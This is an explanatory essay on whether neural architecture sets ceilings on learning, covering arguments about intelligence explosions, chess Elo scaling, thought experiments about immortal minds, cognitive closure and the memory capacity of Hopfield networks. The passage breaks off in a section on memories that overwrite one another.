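# Diminishing returns to intelligence and the limits that neural architecture sets on learning

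## What it means for learning to have a ceiling

A brain learns by changing the connections between its cells. An artificial neural network, a computer program loosely modelled on the brain, learns by changing the numbers that stand in for such connections. Both keep part of their structure as they learn. Ten years of studying Mandarin alters a person's synapses (the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another), but leaves much the same long-range wiring and the same chemistry for strengthening or weakening a synapse. This fixed plan is the architecture of a mind: its units, how they connect, and the rules for changing those connections.

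Whether a mind's architecture limits what it can ever learn matters to arguments about the future of intelligence. Since the statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that clever machines would design cleverer ones, many writers have supposed that enhanced minds (biological, simulated or artificial minds altered to be more capable) could become intelligent without bound. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defends a version of this argument but makes an exception for brains. He argues that an enhanced mind with a biological core may well run into cognitive limits set by brain architecture, and that simulating a brain more faithfully does not, past a certain point, make it more intelligent. The computer scientist Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, says more bluntly that a human brain has a bounded cognitive capacity, so if a technologically augmented brain did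 rapidly become more intelligent, the growth would be in the artificial part. Both treat the limit more as a reasonable assumption than as a claim they need to demonstrate.

### Three ways to get stuck

The learning capacity of an architecture is everything it could come to know or do, given any possible experience. A ceiling is a level that a mind cannot pass, no matter how much time, data or effort goes into learning. Minds can hit a ceiling for different reasons, and a very small learner is enough to illustrate them.

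A simple machine can predict one quantity from another by multiplying its input by a single adjustable number. Engineers call such a number a parameter, and it is roughly comparable to the strength of one synapse. If the machine has 8 bits of memory for that number, a bit being one yes-or-no distinction, the number can take 256 values, so training can leave the machine in at most 256 different states. With more than 256 different lessons, some must leave it in the same state, because the machine has reached its storage capacity, the amount of information it can hold and still retrieve.

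Now suppose that the learning rule makes each correction smaller than the last. Eventually the corrections fall below the smallest step that 8 bits can represent, and the number stops changing, perhaps at a bad value. The machine has lost its plasticity, the ability to keep learning new things, even though it has enough memory to store a better value in the same 8 bits.

However large the machine's memory and however quickly it corrects its number, its predictions always lie on a straight line through zero. It cannot represent how the area of a square depends on the length of its side, because no slope gives the right area for every length. More data only helps the machine find the least bad line.

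All of these look the same from outside, because performance stops improving, but they need different repairs. A machine that runs out of storage needs more memory, one that has lost plasticity needs a new learning rule, and one that can draw only straight lines needs a new architecture, such as one that can also square its input. Whether a given mind has a ceiling is therefore a separate question from whether changing the mind would raise it.

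A dispute about dogs depends on the same distinction. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) adapted an idea from the writer Vernor Vinge that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017) doubted this in *The Singularity May Be Near*, a point-by-point reply. He argued that a dog's neural network is very similar to a human one and might learn to play a decent game with thousands of years of training. Extra time is useless if chess requires a brain structure that dogs lack, but if their brains are plastic enough to do without it, the only limit is the length of a dog's life. Yampolskiy cited reports of people who are missing much of their brain and still have near-normal abilities. That evidence concerns human brains developing or recovering ordinary human abilities, so it doesn't show that a dog's brain could acquire an ability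 no dog has ever had. Yampolskiy conceded that the matter stays speculative without an accurately simulated dog to test.

### From resources to results

More brain cells, computing power or data lead to achievements only indirectly. The resources have to raise learning capacity, that capacity has to become actual ability (a mind capable of learning physics may never be taught it), and the ability has to produce results in the world. Returns can diminish at any of these steps, meaning that each equal increase in input adds less output than the one before.

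The diminishing returns also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that capacity grows as the square root of resources and ability as the square root of capacity. Then multiplying resources by ten thousand multiplies capacity by a hundred and ability by ten.

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote a series of blog posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy about the whole chain from computing power to human well-being. Computing power had grown roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades without making anyone ten billion times happier or healthier. Each doubling helps a little with finding drugs or assessing treatments, and the gains in health come slowly. Nearer the start of the chain, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving a language model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the computing power in training,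 based on a widely used formula for how such models improve with scale. Near the other end, they observe that any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. A stronger program would win no more often against people, because existing programs already win.

One slow part can hold back a whole process. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad compares AI progress to liquid leaving a bottle, where the neck limits the flow however wide the rest of the bottle is.

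### Returns that shrink without stopping

Diminishing returns do not always mean a ceiling. Suppose output depends on x, the amount of some input. If output is 1 − 1/x, ten units of input give 0.9, a hundred give 0.99 and a thousand give 0.999, but no amount gives 1. If output is log x (the base-ten logarithm, which rises by one each time x is multiplied by ten), the same inputs give 1, 2 and 3. In both cases each added unit raises output by less than the last, but the logarithm has no upper limit. It does grow very slowly, and an output of 100 would take 10<sup>100</sup> units, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

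Walsh and Yampolskiy disagreed over exactly this. Walsh was arguing against a technological singularity, by which he meant the point where a machine becomes able to redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. He expected machines to overtake people within 30 or 40 years; he doubted only the runaway. A system might improve itself an infinite number of times, he wrote, and still not get far. If it starts at 1, gains a half, and then gains half as much at each further step, its level is

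1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

which creeps towards 2 and never gets there. Chalmers had already raised a similar worry, with gains of 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5. Compounded forever, those come to about 21 percent in total.

Yampolskiy answered with the harmonic series:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …

Here too every step is smaller than the one before, yet the sum grows past any number, because the terms can be split into groups that each add up to more than a half. The first group is 1/3 and 1/4, the second is the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8, and the third is the eight terms after those. The groups continue without end, each twice as long as the last.

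This argument seems logically decisive, because whether diminishing returns lead to a ceiling depends on how fast they diminish. It gives much less support to the idea of runaway improvement. The harmonic sum passes 10 only at its 12,367th term, and 20 only after more than 272 million terms, so machines that improved on this schedule would take an extremely long time to improve much unless each generation was very short. Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy had data on which series real machines follow. Walsh relied on the general experience that AI systems improve easily at first and then with great difficulty, and Yampolskiy had said much the same in an earlier paper. Yampolskiy also suggested that a better system might make better discoveries, so that returns don't diminish at all, but this is conjecture.

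### Why the answer depends on the scale

One problem with these curves is that somebody has to choose what the vertical axis measures. Chess is a good example because it has a long record and an agreed rating system.

Chess players have Elo ratings, and only the gap between two ratings matters. It predicts what share of the points the stronger player will take, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Expressed as odds, this prediction is 10^(gap/400) to one. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

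| Elo gap | Odds for the stronger player | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

A program that repeatedly gains 400 points makes steady progress in the left-hand column and exponential progress in the middle one. In the right-hand column, it seems to be approaching a limit.

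*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) finds a linear trend in the strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, with an average gain of 37.6 Elo points a year. Princeton CITP published a similar trend as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because chess skill had risen only linearly while computing power and algorithms had improved exponentially. But Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. Measured by the odds of beating a player of fixed strength, the same progress is exponential. At 37.6 points a year, those odds grow by about 24 percent annually and multiply by ten roughly every eleven years.

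Readers had already raised this objection with Felten. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) grants that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, or the reverse, and that both predict the same results. Felten preferred Elo as the natural scale, partly because American chess officials sort players into classes 200 points wide. But it is hard to see why the way people like to group chess players should settle how intelligence grows.

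Progress per year also differs from progress per unit of input. In the 1957–2019 record, a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about four. Returns to computing power therefore diminish on the odds scale as well as in Elo points. The odds grew exponentially over time because the inputs grew even faster. The programs also improved over the same decades, so better hardware may not account for all of the gain.

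Rescaling a measure of intelligence can remove its ceiling. Hutter imagines a world that contains only chess, where intelligence I ranges from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect play. If intelligence is measured instead by 1/(1 − I), it goes to infinity as play approaches perfection. The same rescaling turns the curve 1 − 1/x into x, which has no diminishing returns. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program that plays slightly better than another is not infinitely more intelligent.

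Sometimes, though, the stretched scale is the sensible one, because what counts as a diminishing return depends on what someone wants the ability for. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, so improvement ends at 100 percent accuracy. The other wants to leave the system alone for as long as possible, and each further cut in the error rate lengthens the job it can finish unattended.

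On any rating scale, a player who reliably beats another ranks higher, and nobody can play better than perfectly. Princeton CITP cited an estimate that perfect play corresponds to a rating of about 3600, put the best programs at 3400 to 3500, and predicted that progress would flatten within a few years. It has not flattened yet. The developers of the chess program Stockfish report that version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points on version 17 and won four times as many pairs of games as it lost. (By the formula above, 46 points is odds of only 1.3 to 1, so the same improvement can look small or large depending on the measure.) *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) puts the leading program at 4101 for a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions, and a different program leads another list at 3829. Each list has its own pool of players, so neither figure shows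 that any program has exceeded 3600. Chess surely has a ceiling, but its height is hard to determine.

### The claim in two forms

The claim that enhanced minds could become unboundedly intelligent has a strict form and a practical one. In the strict form, there is no finite limit, so for any level of intelligence, some enhanced mind will eventually pass it. In the practical form, there may be a limit, but it is far above human level.

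Hardly anyone defends the strict form as a literal forecast. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out endless growth, and Ord is unsure whether anybody in the field believes that a machine's capability will rise to infinity. People argue about the practical form instead. Chalmers sets the bar at a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad, who criticises the idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes its target to be machines "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". The example of chess shows why that wording is risky, since it assumes a scale on which intelligence can be ten or a hundred times greater. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse is vaguer and probably safer. He admits that his argument will fail on some rescaled measures, perhaps a logarithmic one, and asks only for a measure that fits ordinary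 judgements of who is cleverer than whom.

A proof that a brain or network has a ceiling would refute the strict form for that mind. The practical form could easily still hold, depending on how high the ceiling is and whether rebuilding the mind would raise it. Hutter uses a formal measure of intelligence that runs from zero to one, so a maximum exists by definition, and the open question is where people fall on the scale. He doubts that humans are close to the top but says he cannot rule it out. Yampolskiy thinks the limits may be too far off to matter in practice. Walsh sees no reason to assume that human intelligence is either near a limit or far from one.

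There may also be several ceilings at different heights. Ord lists the limits of intelligence itself, available matter and energy, silicon chips, and training data. Another limit on the list comes from architecture, because even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what some other design could do with the same computing power. Progress could also stall below all of these ceilings because of limitations in the system that started it.

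## Thought experiments about minds that never stop learning

One way to test whether architecture limits learning is to imagine a mind with unlimited time. If it still gets stuck, lack of time was not the problem. Vinge (1993) gave two such examples, each only a few sentences long, in *Technological Singularity*, an essay about the creation of minds more intelligent than people and its possible consequences.

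Vernor Vinge imagined a person who has stopped ageing but whose mind stays at the same capacity. After a few thousand years, he wrote, that mind would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person", so anyone who wants to live indefinitely needs a mind that grows. He also imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He clearly expected the answer to be no. Vinge used the example to distinguish weak superhumanity, in which a human-level mind merely thinks faster, from strong superhumanity, which takes more than speed. He thought the difference was profound.

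These examples show different limits. The immortal runs out of storage, like the machine with only 8 bits of memory. The dog's brain may have no way to represent the insight, like the machine that could draw only straight lines. A bigger memory would therefore help the immortal but might not help the dog reach the insight.

Vinge's time spans seem to be guesses. He gives the immortal a few thousand years, but he also imagines a mind that runs a million times faster than its captors and says it would probably burn out within a few weeks of their time. One week at that speed is about 19,000 years for the mind, so it would last much longer than the immortal. He shows no calculation for either figure, though part of the loop argument is easy to calculate.

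### How long a finite mind can go without repeating

If three lamps change once a second according to a fixed rule that depends only on which lamps are on now, they will end up repeating the same cycle forever. Three lamps have eight possible patterns, so some pattern must recur within eight steps. The patterns that followed it the first time must then follow it again.

The same reasoning applies to any system that is closed (nothing gets in from outside) and deterministic (its present state fixes the next one). A system with N elements that can each be on or off has 2<sup>N</sup> possible states, so it must return to an earlier state within 2<sup>N</sup> steps. A brain emulation sealed inside a virtual world, on a computer with a fixed amount of memory, would be such a system, as long as N counts the memory that holds both the brain and the virtual world.

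This limit is real but remote. At a thousand steps a second, a system of 47 elements can run for 3,000 years without being forced to repeat a state. With 300 elements there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, and a system that visited a new one every nanosecond would need more than 10<sup>73</sup> years to visit them all. A rule picked at random typically repeats sooner, after roughly the square root of the number of states. For 300 elements that is around 10<sup>45</sup> steps, or more than 10<sup>28</sup> years at the same speed, while the universe is only about 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> years old. Forced repetition therefore can't be what troubles Vinge's immortal after a few thousand years.

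Memory fills up far sooner, because those 300 elements can store only 300 yes-or-no facts. A system that learned one fact a second would be full in five minutes. Doubling the number of elements squares the number of states but only doubles the filling time, to ten minutes.

A mind whose memory is full can keep learning by overwriting what it has, like a diarist with one notebook who erases an old entry to make room for each new one. Its contents could keep changing indefinitely, but the total amount it holds would not grow. This is probably the best reading of Vinge's tape loop, since the loop describes a life that goes on without adding up to anything larger. When a human mind would reach that condition depends on how much a brain can store and how quickly it takes in information, both of which have to be measured.

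### Forgetting, noise and a changing world

Forgetting is less of a loss than the notebook comparison implies, because a mind can discard details and keep the lesson. Someone who learns how to multiply no longer needs to store a long table of products. A full mind could go on improving for a long time by replacing particular facts with general rules that cover more cases in the same space. But it could not improve forever. If a mind has a fixed, finite number of states, at least one of them does best on any given test, and no further learning can beat that score. This argument doesn't establish how high that ceiling is.

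Forgetting also makes exact repetition impossible to notice. If a closed system returns to an earlier state, its memories do too. A mind that remembers seeing this sunset before is in a different state than it was the first time, and even counting the sunsets uses up memory.

Random noise breaks the cycle, because the same state no longer always leads to the same next state. A changing environment also breaks it. For example, if the outside world sets a switch to 0, 1, 00, 11, 000, 111 and so on, in longer and longer runs, the switch never settles into a repeating cycle, even though it has only two states. Real brains are noisy and receive input from a changing world, so the loop theorem doesn't apply to them as it stands. But neither noise nor variety raises a mind's storage capacity, just as the switch still holds only one bit whatever sequence drives it.

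### Whether a finite mind runs out of novelty

People who hope to live for a very long time have also worried that they might run out of interesting things to explore. On a mailing list in 2001, one of them imagined reaching the point where 99.9 percent of the effort brought a 0.1 percent advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied in *Re: Living Forever* (2001) that this was the pessimistic theory. He preferred an optimistic one, in which the range of enjoyable things to explore ("Fun Space") grows exponentially with a mind's processing power. On that theory, a finite brain, probably with a small multiple of human capacity, could run at a trillion times normal speed for as long as the universe has existed, experiencing about 10<sup>22</sup> years, without exhausting Fun Space.

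Yudkowsky (2002) argues in *Singularity Fun Theory* that cleverer minds get bored sooner with any particular problem because they generalise better. A human who has solved a Rubik's Cube might find a four-dimensional version new and exciting, while a superhuman mind would see the same puzzle again. But a cleverer mind can also take on problems that were previously out of reach, and Yudkowsky thinks these outnumber the ones it has outgrown. The evidence comes from the step from apes to humans. In the later Fun Theory essays, Yudkowsky points out that human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, yet people seem to have far more than four times as many ways to enjoy themselves.

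That single comparison between two species is weak support for an exponential law, and Yudkowsky admits he has no mathematical proof. Each extra bit in a problem's description doubles the number of problems one could write down, but many of those would teach the same lesson, and others would be gibberish. In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) tried to formalize the question. They imagined an endless table with a row for every possible mind and a column for every possible piece of information, where an entry is "true" if that mind can turn that information into knowledge and have fun doing it. A mind has infinite fun available if its row contains infinitely many "true" entries. They could not show that any human's row contains infinitely many, and they thought it almost certain that some do not.

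Even if Yudkowsky is right about novelty, Vinge's point still holds. A mind of fixed size could keep meeting new problems for an immense time if it kept forgetting old ones, but it could never know more at once than its memory can hold. Yudkowsky seems to accept something close to this, since he wonders in a later essay whether all the distinct lessons of human history would fit into a single human brain without the mind falling apart.

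Growth would get round the limit, but for how long depends on how fast the mind has to grow. In the 2001 message, Yudkowsky says that an intelligence growing only logarithmically would never run out of Fun Space, but adds that a satisfying life might require growth by some minimum percentage. In an example from a later essay, the value of a life rises with the cube of brain size, and the mind wants its life to get 2 percent better every year. In 350 years, that compounds to a thousandfold improvement, which needs a brain ten times larger. The observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, enough for 80 tenfold enlargements starting from a single atom, so the growth must end within 28,000 years. (A human brain already has something like 10<sup>26</sup> atoms, which leaves about 19,000 years.) The assumptions are arbitrary, but growth at any fixed percentage runs out of atoms fairly soon.

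### Growing without becoming someone else

Vinge also asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have, looking back, with the person it used to be. In 2015 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel turned this into what he called the immortal's dilemma. Given infinite time, a person must either repeat the same experiences without remembering them, or keep having new kinds of experiences until it becomes doubtful that they are still the same person.

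Schwitzgebel generously allows a brain of a hundred trillion neurons, a thousand times the usual round figure for a human brain, with a hundred trillion distinguishable states per neuron. The number of possible brain states then has about 1.4 quadrillion digits. That number is still finite, so an immortal who had been through every state would have to become something other than human to experience anything new. The dilemma depends on time being literally infinite, so it bears on the strict form of the claim about unbounded intelligence. It has little force against the practical form, because a mind could be far beyond human level long before it had used up even a tiny fraction of those states.

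R. Michael Perry, who writes about cryonics (preserving people at low temperature in the hope of reviving them), accepts half of the dilemma. In *Deconstructing Deathism* (Perry, 2013; first published in 2004), he says that cycling through a finite set of experiences would be an "Eternal Return" and not true immortality, so an immortal has to gather information without limit. He then treats the worry about identity as a problem of dilution. If the record of someone's first century eventually makes up only a trillionth of their memory, that century may hardly matter to them any more.

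His answer is a timetable. Suppose that an immortal sets aside a tenth of their time for going over old memories. They could give half of that time to the first century, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. No century would ever lose its share, but the fortieth would get only about a trillionth of the time. A gentler rule gives the nth century the fraction

c × (1/(n + c − 1) − 1/(n + c))

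where c is any positive number. With c = 10, the first century gets about 9 percent, the second 7.6 percent and the fortieth still gets 0.4 percent. The shares never add up to more than the whole, because the amount subtracted for each century cancels the amount added for the next.

This neatly solves the problem of attention but not the problem of storage, because every century's record has to be kept somewhere. Perry concedes that nobody knows whether the universe could support such endless growth. Like Vinge, he thinks that a mind of fixed capacity can't keep growing as a person forever.

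### Dogs, people and universal explainers

Vinge's dog is a harder problem, because more storage might not help it. Yampolskiy suggests that a dog could learn chess in a few thousand years, but most people who write about such limits would side with Vinge about the dog. They disagree about what follows for humans. Vinge's example suggests an analogy in which strongly superhuman minds are to people as people are to dogs, and a human who thought for a million years would still not catch up.

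The physicist David Deutsch accepts the part about dogs but rejects the part about people. In a radio interview with KERA (2011), he contrasted humans with species that are "incapable of generating knowledge" and can only adapt to the landscape they live in. On this view, a single threshold separates dogs from people, and all minds past it, including any superhuman machines, differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch calls these minds universal explainers.

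Deutsch's case starts from what makes an explanation good. In *The limits of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Mark Humphries describes a good explanation as one whose details are hard to change without ruining its predictions. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons well because there would be no seasons without it, whereas a story about gods explains them badly because one could swap in different gods and still get four seasons. Every good explanation raises the question of why its details are as they are, so there is always more to explain. People find explanations by making guesses and criticising them, and that method doesn't seem limited to any particular subject. Fourmilab's review of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* concludes that humans can in principle explain everything, and likens this to universality in computing.

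The comparison with computing is probably the best support for the idea. With enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that another computer can. A patient person with a pencil and plenty of paper can do the same, one step at a time. If a superhuman mind is a program, then a human could carry out every step of its thinking.

But someone can carry out the steps without understanding them. In the 2002 essay, Yudkowsky imagines Carol, a person of human intelligence who performs by hand all the operations that make up a superintelligence having fun. She quickly gets bored because she sees only repetitive operations and none of the higher-level patterns. The analogy is also incomplete, because a universal computer runs programs that somebody gives it, whereas an explainer has to come up with the explanations.

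Memory may matter more than Deutsch's "only" suggests. A reply to the online post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that limited memory restricts which concepts and theories a mind can entertain, so a limit of quantity becomes in effect a limit of kind. This seems right for a single brain, which can't hold a theory that takes more bits to state than it can store. And if explanations never run out, as Deutsch says, any brain of fixed size must leave almost all of them unlearned.

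A defender of Deutsch can answer that people supplement their brains by writing things down, dividing up the work and building computers. The philosopher and physicist David Albert, summarising Deutsch's thesis, credits infinite capacities to a community that has mastered the method of explanation, rather than to any one person in it. The Fourmilab review also counts "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among the tools that people might build to complete the task. With such help the claim may well be true, but then it no longer conflicts with Vinge, who also thought that people could get past their limits by making or becoming larger minds.

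### Truths that a mind cannot reach

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Chomsky (2014) agrees with Deutsch that the search for better explanations may be infinite, but objects that something infinite can still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek, and the whole numbers go on forever without including one half. In the same way, human minds might produce new explanations without end and never reach some of the true ones.

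Chomsky's positive case comes from biology. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and a body with no such constraints would be a shapeless blob. He expects that whatever makes people good at some problems likewise makes others inaccessible. He says nobody is surprised when rats can't learn a maze that depends on prime numbers, however much training they get, because rats lack the concept. In a lecture published the same year, Chomsky (2014) applied the point to the "gut brain", the network of nerve cells that runs the digestive system and has some 100 million cells in the small intestine alone. Everyone accepts that its structure determines which tasks it can handle. Chomsky sees no good reason to treat the brain in the head differently, and adds that innate structure may even limit which questions people can ask.

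In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. Armadillos, for example, are closed to arithmetic. McGinn also imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never explain the things we explain with atoms, but it might still notice that something needed explaining. That makes it a good model of how reaching such a limit could feel to a human.

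McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. Introspection reveals experiences but not how the brain produces them, and observing a brain reveals only things laid out in space. McGinn doubts that any spatial property could explain the link. He argues that inference won't help either, because explaining physical observations will only ever require more physical concepts. He concludes that some natural property of the brain produces consciousness, but that human minds cannot form a concept of it.

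Vlerick and Boudry (2017) object in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn confuses having a true theory with grasping it intuitively. A person can firmly grasp a false theory, such as that the Earth is at the centre of the solar system. It should also be possible to have a true theory that nobody finds intelligible, and Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence of bafflement can't rule out our having such a theory of consciousness.

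Newton's theory of gravity looks like a real case of a limit on human understanding. As Chomsky recounts, Newton himself thought it absurd that one body could act on another without touching it, yet the theory worked. Later physicists got used to the absurdity and stopped seeking the kind of understanding Newton had wanted. Chomsky takes this as a sign that people had reached a limit, and he endorses the philosopher John Locke's view that the true nature of matter is beyond human understanding. McGinn, who also believes that such limits exist, says that Locke now looks wrong about the physical world. If two people who believe in these limits can't agree on whether physics has reached one, then bafflement is not a reliable way to find them.

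The objection is a little unfair to McGinn's 1989 paper, which makes an argument about how people form concepts as well as reporting bafflement. But that argument relies heavily on asking readers to imagine a property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicting that they will fail. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, says that the thesis offers an intuition rather than a proper argument, and that McGinn acknowledges this. McGinn's later restatement, *Mysterianism Revisited* (2014), is a list of short assertions, including that the mind is as limited as the body and that it too has an anatomy.

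If McGinn is right, enlarging the human mind would not let it explain consciousness, but changing its architecture might. The difference between being not smart enough and being smart in the wrong way therefore matters for enhancement, although the philosopher Jerry Fodor remarked in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, that the two may come to the same thing. McGinn says that larger frontal lobes would not help our descendants with consciousness as long as they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. But he also distinguishes problems that no possible mind could solve from those closed only to some types of mind, and supposes that most are of the second kind. A mind that thought about brains the way people think about numbers, without relying on the senses, might find consciousness easy to explain.

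None of this settles whether people are past Deutsch's threshold or are more like Vinge's dog. People can say with some confidence that rats can't learn a prime number maze because people know what a prime number is, so they can build the maze, train the rats and check each turn against the right answer. Nobody can test humans this way on a question whose answer no human knows, and failure to solve a problem doesn't show whether it is beyond human minds or only very hard. Vinge's dog is weak evidence for a similar reason. Readers have to judge what a dog could learn in a thousand years from dogs that live for ten or fifteen, so their conclusions mostly reflect what they already thought about dogs. Chomsky suggests instead finding out which parts of human cognition are innate and then inferring from their structure what they can and can't do, as a biologist would with the gut.

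## What mathematics proves about finite learners

Chomsky proposed using a mind's structure to infer what it can learn. This is hard to do for a brain because nobody has a complete description of one, but it is much easier for artificial networks that a few equations can describe. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and physicists have worked out how much several such networks can learn, and some theorems apply to every learner that a computer could run.

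### A memory made of connections

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores memories in the strengths of its connections. It has N units, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and every unit connects to every other. To store a pattern of ons and offs, the learning rule raises the weight (the strength) of the connection between any two units that match in that pattern, and lowers it between any two that differ. This follows an idea of the psychologist Donald Hebb, that connections strengthen between cells that are active together. After p patterns, the weight between units i and j is

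w<sub>ij</sub> = (1/N) × (the sum of x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub> over all p patterns)

where x<sub>i</sub> is the value of unit i in a pattern.

Recall starts from a damaged copy of a pattern. Each unit in turn adds up the values of the other units, each multiplied by its connecting weight, and turns on if the total is positive and off if it is negative. If the network isn't storing too many patterns, it usually settles into the stored pattern closest to the damaged copy.

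Patterns interfere with each other because they share the same connections. When the network is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern pushes each unit the right way with a strength of about 1. The other patterns together push it at random, with a typical strength of √(p/N), which is 0.37 for 138 patterns and 1,000 units. This random push outweighs the correct one about four times in a thousand, so roughly four units flip and the pattern is still easy to recognise. But every wrong unit adds to the noise for the others. Beyond about 138 patterns, the errors cause more errors until the network reaches a state with little resemblance to the memory. Old and new memories fail together because Hebb's rule gives them all equal weight.

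In general, the limit is about 0.138N patterns for N units. Hopfield estimated 0.14N from an argument much like this one. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky refined the figure in 1985 with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets that gives precise answers without a full proof. Stojnic (2024), in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*, reached the same value, 0.137906, by a different route, and simulations agree with it. Stojnic cites an older rigorous guarantee of only 0.113N, or 113 patterns for 1,000 units. Strictly, all these figures apply in the limit of very large networks.

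The network can store fewer patterns if it must recall them without any wrong units. The limit is then about N/(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. That comes to 72 patterns for 1,000 units and about 36,000 for a million, so a network a thousand times larger can perfectly recall only five hundred times as many patterns.

### The best possible weights

Hebb's rule is simple, but it leaves most of the connections' storage capacity unused. In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated that a network of N units could store up to 2N random patterns with the best possible weights, however they were found. A network of 1,000 units could therefore store 2,000 patterns.

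The 2 is easiest to understand from an older count by Thomas Cover, which Cruciani (2022) sets out in *On the capacity of neural networks*. It concerns a perceptron, a single unit that forms a weighted sum of N inputs and answers yes or no depending on the sign. There are 2<sup>p</sup> ways to label p examples yes or no. As long as the examples have no special coincidences among them, the number of labellings that the perceptron can learn is

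C(p, N) = 2 × [B(p−1, 0) + B(p−1, 1) + … + B(p−1, N−1)]

where B(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

For instance, a perceptron with two on-off inputs and an adjustable threshold has N = 3, because the threshold counts as one more input. The two inputs have four combinations, which can be labelled in 16 ways, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labellings that the perceptron can learn. The two it cannot learn are "exactly one input is on" and its opposite. Three perceptrons together can detect when exactly one input is on. One checks whether at least one input is on, another checks whether at least one is off, and the third checks whether both are true.

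When a perceptron has many inputs, the share of labellings it can learn falls abruptly from nearly all to almost none as the number of examples grows. With N = 1,000 inputs, it can learn every labelling of 1,000 examples, about 99 percent of the labellings of 1,900, exactly half of those of 2,000, and about 1.5 percent of those of 2,100. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) defines the capacity as the largest number of examples for which at least half of the labellings are learnable, so the capacity is 2N.

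Every unit in Hopfield's network is a perceptron that reads the other units, so the same limit applies to the whole memory. Gardner's own method was more general. Mézard (1989) explains in *The space of interactions in neural networks* that Gardner considered all possible settings of the weights and calculated what fraction would hold every pattern. Each new pattern shrinks that fraction, which reaches zero at 2N patterns. Mézard adds that known training methods can reach this limit. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (2013) reports that mathematicians later established Gardner's formula.

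The bound assumes weights of unlimited precision. In *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, Krauth and Mézard (1989) allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1. A network of 1,000 units then has about a million connections that hold one bit each, enough for 1,000 random patterns of 1,000 bits. No learning rule could therefore store more than N patterns in a network of N units. They calculated that the best weights store 0.83N patterns, broadly in line with computer experiments.

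| Weights in a network of 1,000 units | Random patterns held | Bits per connection |
|---|---|---|
| Hebb's rule, perfect recall | 72 | 0.07 |
| Hebb's rule, then rounded to +1 or −1 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Hebb's rule, a few errors allowed | 138 | 0.14 |
| Best weights limited to +1 or −1 | 830 | 0.83 |
| Best weights of any value | 2,000 | 2 |

The units and connections are the same in every row. Replacing Hebb's rule with the best possible learning rule gains more than making the network ten times larger.

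Under Hebb's rule, a memory's pull depends on the square of its resemblance to the network's current state. Stojnic (2026), in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*, surveys networks that use steeper functions, such as higher powers. With cubes, capacity grows as N<sup>2</sup>, and with exponential functions it grows exponentially. The counting argument still holds, because a million random patterns of 1,000 bits each amount to a billion bits, which the network must store somewhere, such as in extra units or more elaborate connections. Stojnic also notes that the link to real neurons is less clear for these rules than for Hebb's.

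### Memories that overwrite one another

The weights in Hopfield's network can grow without limit as memories accumulate, which no physical connection can do. Fusi (2021) recounts in *Memory capacity of neural network models* how this problem became apparent in the early 1990s, when Amit led a project to build a memory network on an electronic chip. New memories erased old ones so quickly that the chip could store practically nothing, and Amit and Fusi then worked out why.

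Consider a synapse that is either weak or strong. Each new memory has some probability q of setting its strength, and a synapse that has just been set keeps no trace of anything earlier. After t further memories, the fraction of synapses that still carry a particular memory is

q(1 − q)<sup>t</sup>

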